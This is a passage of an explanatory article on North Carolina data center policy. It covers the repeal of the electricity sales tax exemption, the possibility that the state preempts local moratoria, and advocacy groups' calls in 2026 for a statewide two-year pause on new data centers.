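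Lawmakers did end the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in the budget, a change the state expects to bring in $21.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year. House Bill 1189 would have required more disclosure by making data centers apply each year for a certificate before claiming any exemption, but the bill failed. Governor Josh Stein had questioned the tax breaks in April and estimated that they would cost $450 million a year if developers built every data center then proposed in the state.

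### Could the state stop towns from regulating?

Frank Lay, an attorney and the mayor pro tem of Clyde, warned residents in April that state legislators were looking at taking away local authority over data centers, a step known as preemption. Lay did not name a bill, and Carolina Journal's account of the 2026 proposals includes none that would bar local moratoria.

The Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds* reports that none of the legislative candidates it reached in the western mountains supported preemption. Those candidates included the House majority whip, Karl Gillespie, and Senator Kevin Corbin, both Republicans, who said they had heard no discussion of it in Raleigh. Their opposition makes a preemption bill less likely, but a few candidates from one region don't represent the whole legislature.

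Lay's concern is reasonable because the legislature has acted suddenly before. It used the 2023 budget to ban local rules on plastic bags and other packaging, and it made the down-zoning change in a disaster recovery act. It has also barred local zoning from completely excluding several other land uses, and it could add data centers to that list. Such a law would overturn Clay County's ban but could leave Salisbury's standards in place.

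### The campaign for a statewide pause

On October 13, 2026, four groups, including Yadkin Riverkeeper and No Data Center Rural Hall, demanded that North Carolina lawmakers pass a two-year statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, according to *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC* (Moody, 2026).

Other groups asked Governor Stein to act instead. The petition *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina* calls on him to stop all new data centers, whatever their size, for two years. It also calls for an end to state tax incentives and to Duke Energy's recruitment of data centers. A pause that broad could delay a hospital's or university's data center as well as an AI campus.

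Taylor reported that organizers of the October 28 event in Chatham County said it made Chatham the sixth county to call for a statewide moratorium, after Vance, Forsyth, Richmond, Durham and Buncombe. The count seems to refer to local campaigns rather than votes by county boards, since Forsyth's commissioners had rejected even a local pause a few weeks earlier.

On November 10, the environmental group NC WARN announced statewide ads criticizing Governor Stein's record. The ads feature his remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's plans for a data center in Richmond County in 2025, according to *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development* (Heilman, 2026). Stein had not ordered a freeze by November 10.

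Campaigners can point to New York's executive order, which lasts up to a year while the state writes rules, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Stein probably could not do as much alone. As governor, he can direct state agencies, which issue some of the environmental permits a large site needs. But cities and counties grant zoning approvals under powers the legislature gave them, so halting those approvals would probably require a new law.
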